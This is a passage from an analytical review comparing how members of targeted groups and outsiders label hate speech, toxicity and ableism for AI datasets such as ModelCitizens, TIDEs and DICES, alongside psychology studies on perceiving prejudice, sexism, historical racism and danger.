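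The researchers had made the task easier by splitting it into two questions. Annotators first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In an earlier trial, ten other workers had answered a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was only 0.175. In the main study, the workers' Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49. Because the workers were different people, the new questions may not explain all of the higher agreement, but they probably replaced some of the judgment an expert would otherwise supply. The expert often drew the same distinction in notes, for instance describing a comment as restrictive on immigration but not clearly derogatory.

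Hakimi and colleagues use the result to justify treating the crowd's majority labels as correct. It shows that one expert rarely objected to those labels. It would be weaker evidence about coded language, which the expert might have missed along with everyone else.

### Why the directions differ

| Insiders | Why researchers chose them | Compared with | What the insiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton and colleagues' two domain experts | Knowledge of the community | Two trained students | Marked much more aggression |
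| Patton, Pyrooz and colleagues' young men | Gang involvement | The researchers' expectations | Saw fewer threats |
| Waseem's activists | Knowledge of hate speech | Unselected crowdworkers | Labeled less as hate |
| Nkemelu and colleagues' context experts | Knowledge of Myanmar | Their own earlier labels | Labeled much less as hate after feedback |
| Hakimi and colleagues' expert | Subject expertise | The crowd's majority | Labeled about the same amount |

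Insiders label more content as harmful than other annotators do in some studies, but not in all of them. If they simply had a lower threshold, they would do so in every study, so the idea that experience makes people oversensitive is at best incomplete.

Knowledge could explain much of the variation, because it moves insiders' labels away from how the content looks on the surface. A photo of teenagers making hand signs looks innocent to most people, but someone who understands the signs will find more aggression in it. Someone who understands a violent song lyric or a tweet with a slur in it will sometimes find less aggression than most people do. Whether insiders find more or less overall then depends on how researchers gathered the material. Collecting everything that certain users post brings in threats that most people would miss, while searching for offensive words brings in harmless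 posts that look offensive. German comments about immigration may contain relatively few of either.

How strict insiders look also depends on the comparison group. Patton and colleagues' students, who had been trained to think about race and their own position, marked very little. Waseem's crowdworkers, who had not gone through any selection, marked a lot. An insider with the same threshold in both studies could therefore look strict compared with the students and lenient compared with the crowdworkers.

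These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and with so few people, personality could explain much of what the studies found. The studies also used "expertise" to mean different things. Only the young men who had been in gangs were definitely chosen for direct experience, and neither study of them compared their labels with those of outsiders who labeled the same tweets under the same instructions. Using experts' labels as the standard, as other researchers often do, doesn't avoid the problem. Hettiachchi and colleagues scored their crowdworkers' accuracy on misogynistic tweets against labels that two of the researchers produced and a legal expert reviewed, and they acknowledge that those labels are not equivalent to ground truth.

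A study like the one in Chicago could show more about why insiders and outsiders label tweets differently if it asked annotators two questions about each tweet instead of one. Annotators would first say what a gesture, name or line refers to, which researchers could often check against song lyrics, court records or news reports. They would then say whether the tweet is aggressive. If insiders did better on the first question, that would show they knew more about the references. If both groups gave the same answer to the first question but different answers to the second, they would differ in their threshold for calling a tweet aggressive or in what they mean by the word.

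## Datasets labeled by members of the targeted groups

Researchers can learn little about a whole community from a panel of two or eight insiders, so some have recruited more people from the groups that harmful posts target. Most of them lean toward perspectivism. They have to decide whom to recruit, how to handle conflicting labels, and whose label counts as correct.

Dataset creators usually recruit annotators through the profile questions on a site such as Prolific, where people take surveys for pay. These questions identify who belongs to a group but not who has suffered abuse. The annotator details that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists for various datasets are also mostly demographic. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that people from a targeted community should review content about it. But it also warns that the work exposes them to slurs and threats, and that recruiting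 them doesn't settle who can legitimately speak for the community.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) calls the practice of keeping every conflicting label "strong perspectivism." Developers who do this still need a standard for measuring accuracy. Anyone who reports that a program is 75% accurate has to say whose labels it matched.

### ModelCitizens

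*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Of these posts, 2,520 come from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The other 4,302 are versions of the same posts set in Reddit conversations. The AI model GPT-4o wrote a hostile and a friendly conversation around each post, and people from the groups removed the implausible ones.

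The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States. Three insiders (members of the group the post was about) and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Annotators judged how toxic, offensive or harmful the post was to the group, not to themselves, so outsiders had to guess other people's reactions while insiders could draw on their own.

Insiders and outsiders labeled 27.5% of the posts differently. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the insiders found a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the outsiders did. Both terms imply that the insiders' label is correct.

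Chance probably explains much of the 27.5% disagreement. Agreement among the annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. Two trios drawn from a single population that agreed this weakly would still label roughly a fifth of the posts differently. But for several groups the disagreements leaned consistently in one direction, which chance wouldn't explain.

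#### Why insiders aren't simply more sensitive

Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than annotators from those groups did. When outsiders and Jewish annotators disagreed about posts about Jewish people, the outsiders' rating was also more often the higher one. In disagreements over posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders gave the higher rating roughly as often as the lower one.

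Asian insiders gave higher harm ratings than outsiders did, but insiders who were Black, LGBTQ+ or women gave lower ones. In signal detection terms, a lower threshold for seeing harm among insiders would explain the result for Asian annotators but not the others.

Inside knowledge could produce such a pattern, as it may have done in the small panels, but so could outsiders using a different threshold for harm for each group. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to harm against certain groups. An outsider who has heard a great deal about racism against Black people may expect them to object to almost anything, but may mistake a stereotype about Asian people for a compliment. The pattern could then appear even if insiders had no special knowledge.

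The direction of the difference can vary even for one group. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black annotators tended to rate equally hateful comments higher when they targeted Black people, but in ModelCitizens, Black annotators gave lower ratings than outsiders. The two studies asked different questions, and the ModelCitizens posts were machine-written statements that GPT-4o had picked as informative, so neither result necessarily holds for ordinary social media.

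#### How detectors performed

Suvarna and colleagues tested how well ten existing AI systems matched the insiders' labels on 669 of the posts. They also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the insiders' labels for the remaining posts. The last two columns of this table are estimates based on the published accuracy and F1 scores and the assumption that 40% of the test posts were toxic, as in the whole dataset.

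| Program | Accuracy (%) | Toxic posts caught (%) | Harmless posts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Google) | 58.6 | 13 | 11 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-o4-mini (OpenAI) | 69.7 | 94 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.3 | 82 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on insiders' labels | 75.2 | 79 | 27 |

Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, did no better than a program that never flagged anything, which would have scored about 60%. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that existing detectors do badly because their makers relied too much on outsiders' labels. But outsiders mostly exaggerated harm, while the two dedicated moderation tools in the table mostly missed it, so the explanation doesn't fit those tools. Perspective missed harm partly because the researchers set a high cutoff for its scores. Their explanation fits GPT-o4-mini better, since it flagged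 nearly half of the harmless posts. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Training on the insiders' labels raised Llama's d′ from about 1.0 to about 1.4, so the model got better at telling posts that insiders called toxic from those they called harmless, rather than just flagging fewer posts.

It isn't clear that the labels had to come from insiders. The same model reached 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels, which was about three quarters of the improvement, and 74.9% when trained on the majority label of all six annotators. With insiders' labels, it got two more posts right out of 669 than with everyone's, and about 19 more than with outsiders'. The comparison also favors the insiders, because all three versions were scored against their labels.

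Suvarna and colleagues also tested their model on HateModerate, which measures whether a program follows Facebook's written policies and so comes closer to a standard independent of both groups of labelers. The model's F1 score was 76.0, compared with 74.3 for the untrained Llama. They didn't report a HateModerate score for the version trained on outsiders' labels, so the small gain may have come from training on human labels of any kind.

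### Transphobia labeled by trans and nonbinary people

*TIDEs* (Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues, 2025) relied on four trans or nonbinary annotators. The researchers met each one beforehand to check that they were familiar with online transphobia. The annotators therefore probably had more direct experience of this harm than a typical sample of trans people, though the study didn't measure that experience.

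The dataset contains 3,479 posts from Tumblr, Reddit, YouTube and Truth Social. The first author and one of the annotators labeled each post "transphobic" or "not transphobic", using a shared list of examples that the annotators could add to. They disagreed on 543 posts, or 16%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.68. This level of agreement is high for this kind of task. Sharing a list and having the first author label every post probably helped.

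The annotators knew some things that many outsiders wouldn't, such as that "TIM" is a hostile abbreviation for "trans-identified male". The researchers published the list of examples, so outsiders can now learn some of this too.

Other disagreements had little to do with knowledge. One commenter couldn't see why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the comment misgendered a trans woman, and the other thought it defended a trans man. Neither could know what the commenter had meant, but they reasonably settled on "transphobic" because judging anyone's gender by appearance seemed wrong to them either way.

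The pairs discussed every disagreement until they agreed, so the dataset has one final label per post. Lameiro and colleagues call their approach perspectivist, but this is the weak form of perspectivism. Notes such as "anti-man" or "uninformed" on some of the hardest posts partly make up for the single label.

A model trained on the labels matched them on 82% of test posts. Perspective matched them on 63% or 71%, depending on which of its scores the researchers used. A much simpler program that only counted words reached 79%, so most of what the model learned could have been vocabulary. Lameiro and colleagues think their model needs more work before anyone uses it to remove posts. No cisgender people labeled the same posts, so the study can't show whether trans people label transphobia differently, let alone better.

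### Disabled people and AI systems on ableism

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) did include raters from outside the targeted group in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist (demeaning to disabled people). 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments on a scale of 1 to 10, and AI systems rated all 200.

| Average ableism rating | Ableist comments | Other comments |
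|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Claude rated both ableist and non-ableist comments higher than disabled people did, which looks like a lower threshold. Disabled people rated only the ableist comments higher than non-disabled people did. On its face, this second pattern suggests that disabled people have greater sensitivity in the signal detection sense, and it is some of the better evidence for that in these datasets.

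That reading has two problems. First, the ableist comments came largely from posts in which disabled people had called something out as offensive, or from their accounts in earlier research, so disabled people had in effect helped decide which comments counted as ableist. Second, many of the other comments were very easy to label. One complained that Reddit is toxic, and even someone with a low threshold for ableism wouldn't see any in that. A fairer test would need harmless comments that look ableist. The dataset has at least one, which protests that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism and Claude rated it 6.6, but Phutane and colleagues don't report a rating from non-disabled people.

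The three toxicity detectors tested, including Perspective, gave the ableist comments average toxicity scores between 3.3 and 4.0, compared with 7.07 from disabled people. The language models came closer to disabled people's ratings, but tended to underrate the toxicity of comments that sounded kind. Disabled people rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40 for toxicity, while Gemini rated it 2.60. These were 2024 models, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

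The written explanations reveal more about what disabled people know. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was only that the comment showed a misunderstanding of disability. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some vision. That fact can be checked and shows why the comment is wrong, whereas Claude's explanation would fit almost any comment about disability. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations and often found them vague, clinical or judgmental. But the study didn't compare disabled people's explanations with those of non-disabled people, who might also have known about partial sight.

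"Disabled" is also a broad category. Of the 170 disabled participants, 58% reported a psychological disorder and 32% were blind or had low vision, so many of those who rated comments about blindness could probably see well.

### Chatbot conversations and a diverse pool

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited a mixed pool of people rather than targets of a particular harm. They collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the part of the dataset designed to compare groups, they recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers across age and racial groups, and removed 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each judged the same 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about dangers such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe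 for that rater.

The researchers published every rater's answers, so anyone can combine them differently. Like Goyal and colleagues, they acknowledge that they use demographics as a proxy, in their case for social experience.

Company safety experts also labeled the conversations, and their labels differed from those of the pool's majority on 34% of them. The experts saw a danger that the majority didn't in 30% of the conversations, and the majority saw one that the experts didn't in 4%. The experts may have known more, but they had also written the guidelines for this kind of rating, and majority voting may have hidden dangers that a minority of the raters saw.

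Raters in this dataset agreed only slightly more with members of their own demographic group than with other raters. *GRASP* (2023) divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with other raters, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.14 for Latino raters, and the highest was 1.26, for white men. Experience of being a target can't easily explain why white men had the highest ratio.

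### Can an insider be wrong?

ModelCitizens treats insiders' labels as correct, so an outsider majority that disagrees with them is counted as missing a harm or exaggerating one. If it had treated the outsiders' labels as correct, the same ratings would have shown Black annotators missing harm and Asian annotators exaggerating it. The ratings don't show which group is right, and no result could have counted against the insiders, so the dataset can't be evidence that they label more accurately.

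A perspectivist can reply that this objection applies only if there is a truth about toxicity apart from how people react. If the labels are meant to describe a group's reactions, using those reactions as the standard is no more circular than measuring voters' preferences by asking them.

This reply seems right, and it suits the question that ModelCitizens asked, but it supports treating insiders as authorities only on their own reactions. It doesn't show that they are right about what a coded phrase means or whether a threat is serious, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* accepts that some disagreement on factual matters is error. Suvarna and colleagues go further than the reply supports when they suggest that insiders' labels may be more reliable signals of toxicity.

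The reply also makes the group the authority rather than any one member. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) applies this idea by using a dataset in which at least 50 people from the targeted group rated each comment for themselves. Their average rating is the standard, and separate participants try to predict it, so an individual member of the group can be wrong.

ModelCitizens used three members of the targeted group to label each post, which is much less reliable than using a larger panel. If 60% of a community would find a post toxic, a randomly chosen panel of three, voting by majority, would call it harmless 35% of the time, compared with about 7% for a panel of 51. The panel also has to resemble the community, but 90% of the Jewish annotators in ModelCitizens were men.

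### How much insiders disagree

A group's reactions can serve as a standard only to the extent that its members share them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* using reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. The team, which included two researchers who had also worked on ModelCitizens, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement among the labelers, measured by alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and barely above chance, at 0.06, for the n-word.

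Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to provide a reliable gold standard. The posts were unusually hard to label because they came without the surrounding conversation and often without any sign of who had written them. Telling annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group hardly improved agreement. Alpha on whether to report a post was 0.18, compared with 0.15 when they were told to assume the author was an outsider. The annotators also had no training. In interviews, they described different personal histories with the words, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement was sincere.

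Labelers disagreed less when the harm was more concrete. For *DisaBench* (2026), Kim, Tanase and Mallon had four people with disabilities and expertise in accessibility or AI testing judge 525 chatbot replies, with two people judging each reply. They disagreed on 27.2% of the replies, about the same rate as insiders and outsiders in ModelCitizens, though that study compared groups of three rather than individuals. Kappa averaged 0.31. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but only 0.18 for replies that might ignore a disability and 0.09 for those that might be pitying. Whether a sympathetic sentence is pitying depends much more on the reader than whether a blind person should touch a hot pan to check an egg, which has a factual answer.

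The same four people also rated how harmful the prompts were. Their median ratings ran from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. They apparently agreed on which harms were worse but had different thresholds for a high rating. Each gave the highest ratings to categories connected with their own disability. A developer who recruits "disabled annotators" will therefore get different labels depending on which disabilities the annotators have.

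As in the surveys, low agreement among insiders doesn't prove that they lack knowledge or that every label is a valid perspective. Schouten and colleagues had annotators review their disagreements with one another's choices in view. The annotators separated plain mistakes from cases where both answers were acceptable and from disagreements they couldn't explain in either of these ways. Insiders could do the same. Even a perspectivist can count a label as an error if the insider who chose it admits the mistake on a second look, though the method would miss any mistake that all the insiders share.

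## Laboratory tests of recognizing prejudice and abuse

Psychology experiments can test whether insiders judge correctly because the right answers don't come from the insiders themselves. A dataset that treats insiders' labels as correct can't test this. In some experiments, participants judge the prejudice of a stranger they have watched, and their judgments are compared with the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. In others, they decide whether an event in a history quiz really happened. None of the participants were labeling text for AI, and some of the answer keys are less reliable than they look. The experiments on prejudice compare people by race or gender, while those on abuse compare people by what has happened to them.

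### Reading prejudice in silent video

In 2005, the psychologists Jennifer Richeson and Nicole Shelton had 30 Black and 30 White Americans watch silent 20-second clips of White people talking with either a Black or a White partner. The judges rated each speaker's nonverbal behavior. Richeson and Shelton then checked how well the ratings predicted the speaker's racial bias, as measured by a questionnaire and by the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times how quickly a person sorts Black and White faces together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Black judges' ratings predicted both measures better than White judges' ratings did, but only when the speaker's partner was Black.

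The Black judges seem to have been more sensitive, since a stricter standard couldn't produce this result. A judge who rated every speaker one point colder would still put them in the same order, and so would predict their bias equally well. Perhaps the Black judges were more sensitive to how someone treats a Black person in particular. But a White speaker's prejudice against Black people may not show in a conversation with another White person, in which case those clips contained no signs of it to detect.

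A 1978 experiment by Rollman had a similar result. According to the summary in *The accurate perception of anti-Black attitudes* (2025), Black participants were better than White participants at telling highly prejudiced White people from less prejudiced ones. Black participants reported watching specific parts of the body, while White participants reported watching the body as a whole, though people often can't say accurately which cues they used.

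In the 2025 paper, researchers at the University of Rhode Island expected to find the same advantage with more judges. Sixty-one White students took part in what they believed was a practice job interview over Zoom. Each saw a photograph of a Black man or woman and heard a recorded voice. Immediately afterwards, the students completed the Modern Racism Scale, which Sap and colleagues also used in their survey of raters. Then 114 Black and 108 White people, recruited online, each watched 20 or 21 silent clips of the students, each about 30 seconds long. For each clip, they filled in the scale as they thought the student had.

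The researchers correlated each viewer's guesses with the students' real answers. The average correlation was 0.18 for Black viewers and 0.23 for White viewers. Both groups did clearly better than chance, which would give a correlation of 0, but not by much. Viewers with these correlations would correctly pick the more prejudiced of two students roughly 56 or 57 times in 100.

White viewers did slightly better than Black viewers (by 0.20 standard deviations), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) and may well be due to chance. The researchers had planned for enough viewers to detect a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a substantial advantage for Black viewers on these clips.

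The two groups also relied on much the same cues, inferring more prejudice when a student smiled less or looked angrier. Students who looked angrier did tend to score higher on the scale, with a correlation of 0.27. Smiling was a weaker guide, and both groups gave it more weight than it deserved. Its correlation with the students' scores was only −0.17, which could be chance, compared with −0.40 for Black viewers' guesses and −0.35 for White viewers' guesses.

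Viewers of both races were more accurate when the interviewer appeared to be a woman, though nobody told them the interviewer's gender. The students were more expressive in those interviews, so they probably revealed more. The amount they revealed made a clearer difference to accuracy than the viewer's race did.

Several things could explain why the 2025 study didn't find what the earlier ones had. Richeson and Shelton had only 60 judges, so the advantage they found could have been due to chance. Their speakers talked with a real person, while the students in 2025 talked to a photograph on a screen. Neither study separated Black judges who had often faced discrimination from those who rarely had. The Rhode Island researchers suggest that differences in such experience might make some people more accurate than others, but an average for all Black viewers can't show that.

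### What the prejudice scores leave out

The students averaged 1.46 on the Modern Racism Scale, which ran from 1 to 5, and most of them rejected nearly every prejudiced statement. Some were surely as unprejudiced as they claimed, but others may have given the answers they thought were expected, especially after what they took to be a conversation with a Black interviewer. If a student hid his prejudice on the questionnaire but showed it in his face, a viewer who noticed it would get a lower accuracy score. Black viewers may be especially good at noticing concealed prejudice, but this scoring method would lower their scores for doing so, so the 2025 result can't rule out that advantage.

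The IAT is harder to fake because it measures reaction times instead of asking people what they think. But researchers disagree about how well those reaction times predict how people treat others. In one well-known experiment, White participants with more biased IAT scores were less friendly to a Black experimenter than to a White one, but the result did not hold up when another team reanalyzed the data. A review of 38 studies found a correlation of 0.25 between questionnaires on prejudice and prejudiced behavior. Implicit measures, which infer attitudes from reaction times, did not predict behavior significantly better or worse.

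Random errors in an answer key pull every judge's score toward chance, which makes a real difference between groups harder to see but rarely creates a false one. The Black judges in 2005 did better whether their answers were scored against the IAT or a questionnaire, so the choice of answer key is unlikely to fully explain why the two studies disagree.

Both keys also measure a private attitude, not a harmful act. A viewer may correctly see that a student was curt with the interviewer even if the student holds no prejudice. An annotator deciding whether a post is degrading usually doesn't need to know what its writer believes.

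### Women and men judging sexism

Goh, Rad and Hall (2017), in *Bias and accuracy in judging sexism in mixed-gender social interactions*, separately measured whether people overestimate others' sexism on average, which resembles a low threshold, and whether they can tell more sexist people from less sexist ones, which is a form of sensitivity. They also distinguished hostile sexism (open antagonism toward women) from benevolent sexism (idealizing women as people who need men's protection).

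In two studies, a man and a woman interacted and then rated their own and each other's sexism. Women overestimated the men's hostile sexism. Overall, people's ratings of their partners were unrelated to how sexist the partners said they were. In a third study, participants watched brief videos of several students and guessed how each had answered. Women judging men did better than chance on both kinds of sexism, while men judging women did no better than chance on either.

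So women leaned toward seeing hostility in men, but they could also tell more hostile men from less hostile ones. Leaning toward seeing hostility therefore doesn't show that someone is bad at detecting it. If women flag more content as sexist, a developer would be wrong to conclude from that alone that they are merely oversensitive.

It is less clear that women's experience produced the skill. Comparing women's judgments of men with men's judgments of women changes both the judge and the person being judged. Both sexes were better at spotting hostile sexism in men than in women, so male students may just have been easier to read. Participants were also better at recognizing benevolent sexism in their own sex, but if women had learned to recognize it from men's chivalry toward them, they should have been best at recognizing it in men.

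Women also misjudge men they know well. PsyPost's *Women tend to overestimate hostile sexism and underestimate benevolent sexism* (2023) describes research on couples by Waddell and Overall, who found that women rated their partners higher in hostile sexism and lower in benevolent sexism than the men rated themselves. Waddell and Overall suggest that women err on the side of caution, since a woman who overestimates her partner's chivalry may count on protection that he won't provide. If they are right, both errors help women protect themselves, much as an annotator may accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a threat. However, this comparison again relies on the men's own reports, so if men understate their hostility, women who judge it accurately would appear to overestimate it.

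### Knowledge of past racism

Historical facts provide a much more reliable answer key. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013) gave a true-or-false quiz to White students at a midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities. The quiz mixed real events in Black American history with plausible made-up ones. The researchers hypothesized that one reason White Americans perceive less racism today than Black Americans do is that they know less about past racism.

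The quiz mixed real and invented items, which allowed the researchers to calculate d′. One real item was the assassination of the civil rights activist Medgar Evers, and one invented item was the shooting of a man named Paul Ferguson for trying to integrate professional football. The results below are from an analysis of 309 students' answers to the items about racist incidents, which counted an answer of "true" only if the student was reasonably confident of it.

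| Students | Real incidents called true | Invented incidents called true | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75% | 30% | 1.44 |
| White | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |

The Black students accepted almost exactly as many of the invented incidents as the White students did, so they were not simply readier to believe any story of racism. Annotator C showed the same pattern in the earlier example of 1,000 posts.

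The quiz, however, tested knowledge of the past, not the ability to recognize racism in the present. The students also rated how much racism explained various present-day situations, such as a restaurant server attending to all the White customers first. Black students saw more racism in these situations, but their ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. Knowledge of history statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in ratings for policies and institutions and about a quarter of the gap for individual incidents.

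Knowing more history may also change what people expect. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, White participants read about real conspiracies against Black Americans, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. They then found a newspaper-style story about a new anti-Black conspiracy, which the researchers had invented, more plausible than other White participants did. Their knowledge made them readier to believe something false, although knowing about past conspiracies is a good reason to take a new one more seriously.

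#### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies found the same difference in some places and not in others. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, compared Black and White students at one racially diverse university. White students again knew less about past racism, and this helped to explain why they saw less systemic racism in the present. But Strickhouser and colleagues (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, tried twice to repeat the original study at another institution in a different region, and Black and White participants did not differ significantly in what they knew either time. The gap was also much smaller than in the earlier research. Strickhouser and colleagues suggest that the institution or the region may explain the different results.

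If they are right, recognizing racism depends on what people have had the chance to learn, at school or from their families, and being Black is a proxy for that only in some places. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) supports this reading. Among White Americans, Republicans knew less about historical racism than Democrats did, although neither group had been its target.

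The newest test, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression* (Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam, 2025), is about laws and practices that make it harder to vote. Knowledge of voting-rights history helped to explain the gap between Black and White participants in how much racism they saw, but only among people for whom racial identity was important. The researchers also taught participants about past racism in voting policy. The lesson seemed to work best for people of both races with a weak racial identity, while White participants with a strong one saw less racism than before. Outsiders can learn the history that some insiders know, but whether they use it in their judgments depends partly on how they feel about it.

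### When has the man gone too far?

People who were sexually abused as children are two to three times as likely as others to be victimized later. Researchers looking for ways to prevent this have asked whether an earlier assault affects how soon a person recognizes danger. The person who commits an assault is responsible for it, and how quickly a woman responds to a recording doesn't show that she could have prevented an assault.

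Many of these studies use a version of a recorded scene by the researchers Marx and Gross. A man and a woman on a date talk and begin to be intimate. He pressures her, ignores her refusals and eventually threatens her, and the scene ends in a sexual assault. Listeners press a button when they think the man has gone too far. Researchers usually treat a later response as poorer "risk recognition".

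In two early studies, women with more experience of assault were slower to press the button, the opposite of what we would expect if surviving an assault taught people its warning signs. Wilson, Calhoun and Bernat reported in 1999 that women who had been assaulted more than once responded later than women who had been assaulted once. In *The psychophysiological correlates of risk recognition among victims and non-victims* (2005), Soler-Baillo, Marx and Sloan asked college women to indicate when the man became sexually inappropriate. Those with a history of sexual assault took longer than those without.

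Other studies suggest that these results don't hold for all survivors. Bockers, Roepke and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Recognition, Attachment Anxiety, Self-Efficacy, and State Dissociation Predict Revictimization*, played a German version of the scene to 85 women. They distinguished between women who had experienced sexual or physical violence only in childhood or only in adolescence and women who had experienced it from different perpetrators in at least two periods of life.

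| Experience of violence | Number of women | Average response (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| In childhood or adolescence only | 22 | 2:12 |
| In two or more periods of life | 34 | 3:17 |
| None | 29 | 3:56 |

On average, both groups of survivors responded sooner than the women with no such experience, but the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other traits. Bockers and colleagues conclude that repeated violence may not impair recognition, and that women who experienced violence only when young may be unusually quick. They report that an earlier study by Messman-Moore and Brown also found that women victimized only in childhood responded soonest.

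The groups differed in more than their experience of violence, because all the survivors were psychiatric inpatients, while the other women were students and volunteers from the internet. The instructions also differed from those in most earlier studies. Bockers and colleagues told listeners to respond "as soon as you feel uncomfortable with what is happening to Lisa", and most people would presumably feel uncomfortable before they decided that the man had gone too far.

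Reviews of this research don't find a strong relationship in either direction. Gidycz, McNamara and Edwards (2006), in *Women's Risk Perception and Sexual Victimization*, report that several studies linked recognition of risk to past victimization, while others found no link. Some of the studies that found no link suggest that survivors recognize danger as well as anyone but respond to it differently. *A Meta-analysis of the Relationship Between Sexual Victimization and Risk Perception* combined 51 studies using various measures and found an average effect of 0.167 standard deviations. With a difference that small, the scores of survivors and other women would overlap by about 93%. A study that played a dating scene to 94 women from the wider community also did not find the pattern seen in college samples.

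#### What the response time measures

A response time records when someone pressed a button, which depends on more than when they noticed danger. In *Impact of Social Influences on Men and Women's Risk Recognition*, Mercer (2014) had people listen to the scene either alone or beside a person of the opposite sex who was secretly working with the researcher. Those with company took much longer to respond. The companion may have distracted them or made them more reluctant to be the one who objected, but probably didn't make them worse at understanding the recording.

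Survivors may also press late because the recording distresses them. Both groups of survivors in Bockers and colleagues' study scored much higher than the other women on a measure of dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, taken immediately after listening. A woman who feels detached may press late even if she knew from the first minute how the scene would end. Someone who has been through worse may also fully understand the man's behavior but reserve the words "too far" for physical force.

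Most importantly for labeling, these experiments include no harmless scene. Every participant hears the same recording, which ends in an assault, so no response can count as a false alarm. A listener who pressed the button immediately would get the best possible score. In the excerpts that Bockers and colleagues published, the man compliments the woman's dress and invites her outside at 1:25, and she first objects to how he is touching her at 3:55. The quickest group's average response falls between these moments. The experiment can't show whether those women noticed a subtle sign of danger or would feel uncomfortable early in any scene where a man flirts with a woman.

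The scene also has an answer key for how it ends, but none for when a listener should respond. Before the experiment, 20 students and six clinicians agreed that the risk to the woman rose over time, but they didn't mark when a reasonable listener should have noticed it.

Researchers could fix much of this by recording a second set of scenes that begin the same way but in which the man stops when the woman asks him to. They could cut both sets short and ask listeners which scenes will end in coercion. If survivors identified more of the coercive scenes without wrongly picking more of the others, that would be good evidence that they had learned from what happened to them.

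### Abused children and angry faces

Experiments on how maltreated children read faces do include innocent items, such as fearful, sad or happy faces, as well as angry ones. The psychologist Seth Pollak has led most of this research, according to *Recognition of children's emotional facial expressions among mothers*. A child who lives with a violent adult has good reason to learn what anger looks like, and often finds out within seconds whether a scowl means danger.

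A physically abused child might recognize real anger from fainter signs than other children need. In one of Pollak's experiments, pictures of faces became clearer step by step, and physically abused children recognized anger from less visual information than other children did. Alternatively, the child might see anger in faces that show something else, which psychologists call over-attribution. Both would lead the child to identify more angry faces correctly, but only over-attribution would lead the child to mistake more of the other faces for angry ones.

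Suppose one child labels seven of ten angry faces and one of ten fearful faces as angry. Another child labels nine of the angry faces and four of the fearful ones as angry. The second child misses fewer angry faces but is worse at telling anger from fear, with a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the first. The second child would be safer around a violent parent but would more often mistake other people's fear for anger.

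Researchers have found evidence of both early detection and over-attribution. Ardizzi, Martini and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Childhood Maltreatment on the Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotions*, found that street children in Sierra Leone labeled other negative expressions as "anger" more often than other children of the same age. Earlier research had found the same bias in adolescent boys living on the street there. The children had experienced poverty and homelessness as well as maltreatment, so it is hard to say which produced the bias.

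Other results are harder to explain by a bias toward answering "angry". *Facial emotion processing and recognition among maltreated children*, a systematic review, reports that most of the studies it covers found a higher hit rate in abused children across all emotions combined. A child who answers "angry" too often gains hits on angry faces but loses them on fearful and sad ones, so this bias wouldn't normally raise the total. If these children do get more faces right overall, they must be better at telling some expressions apart.

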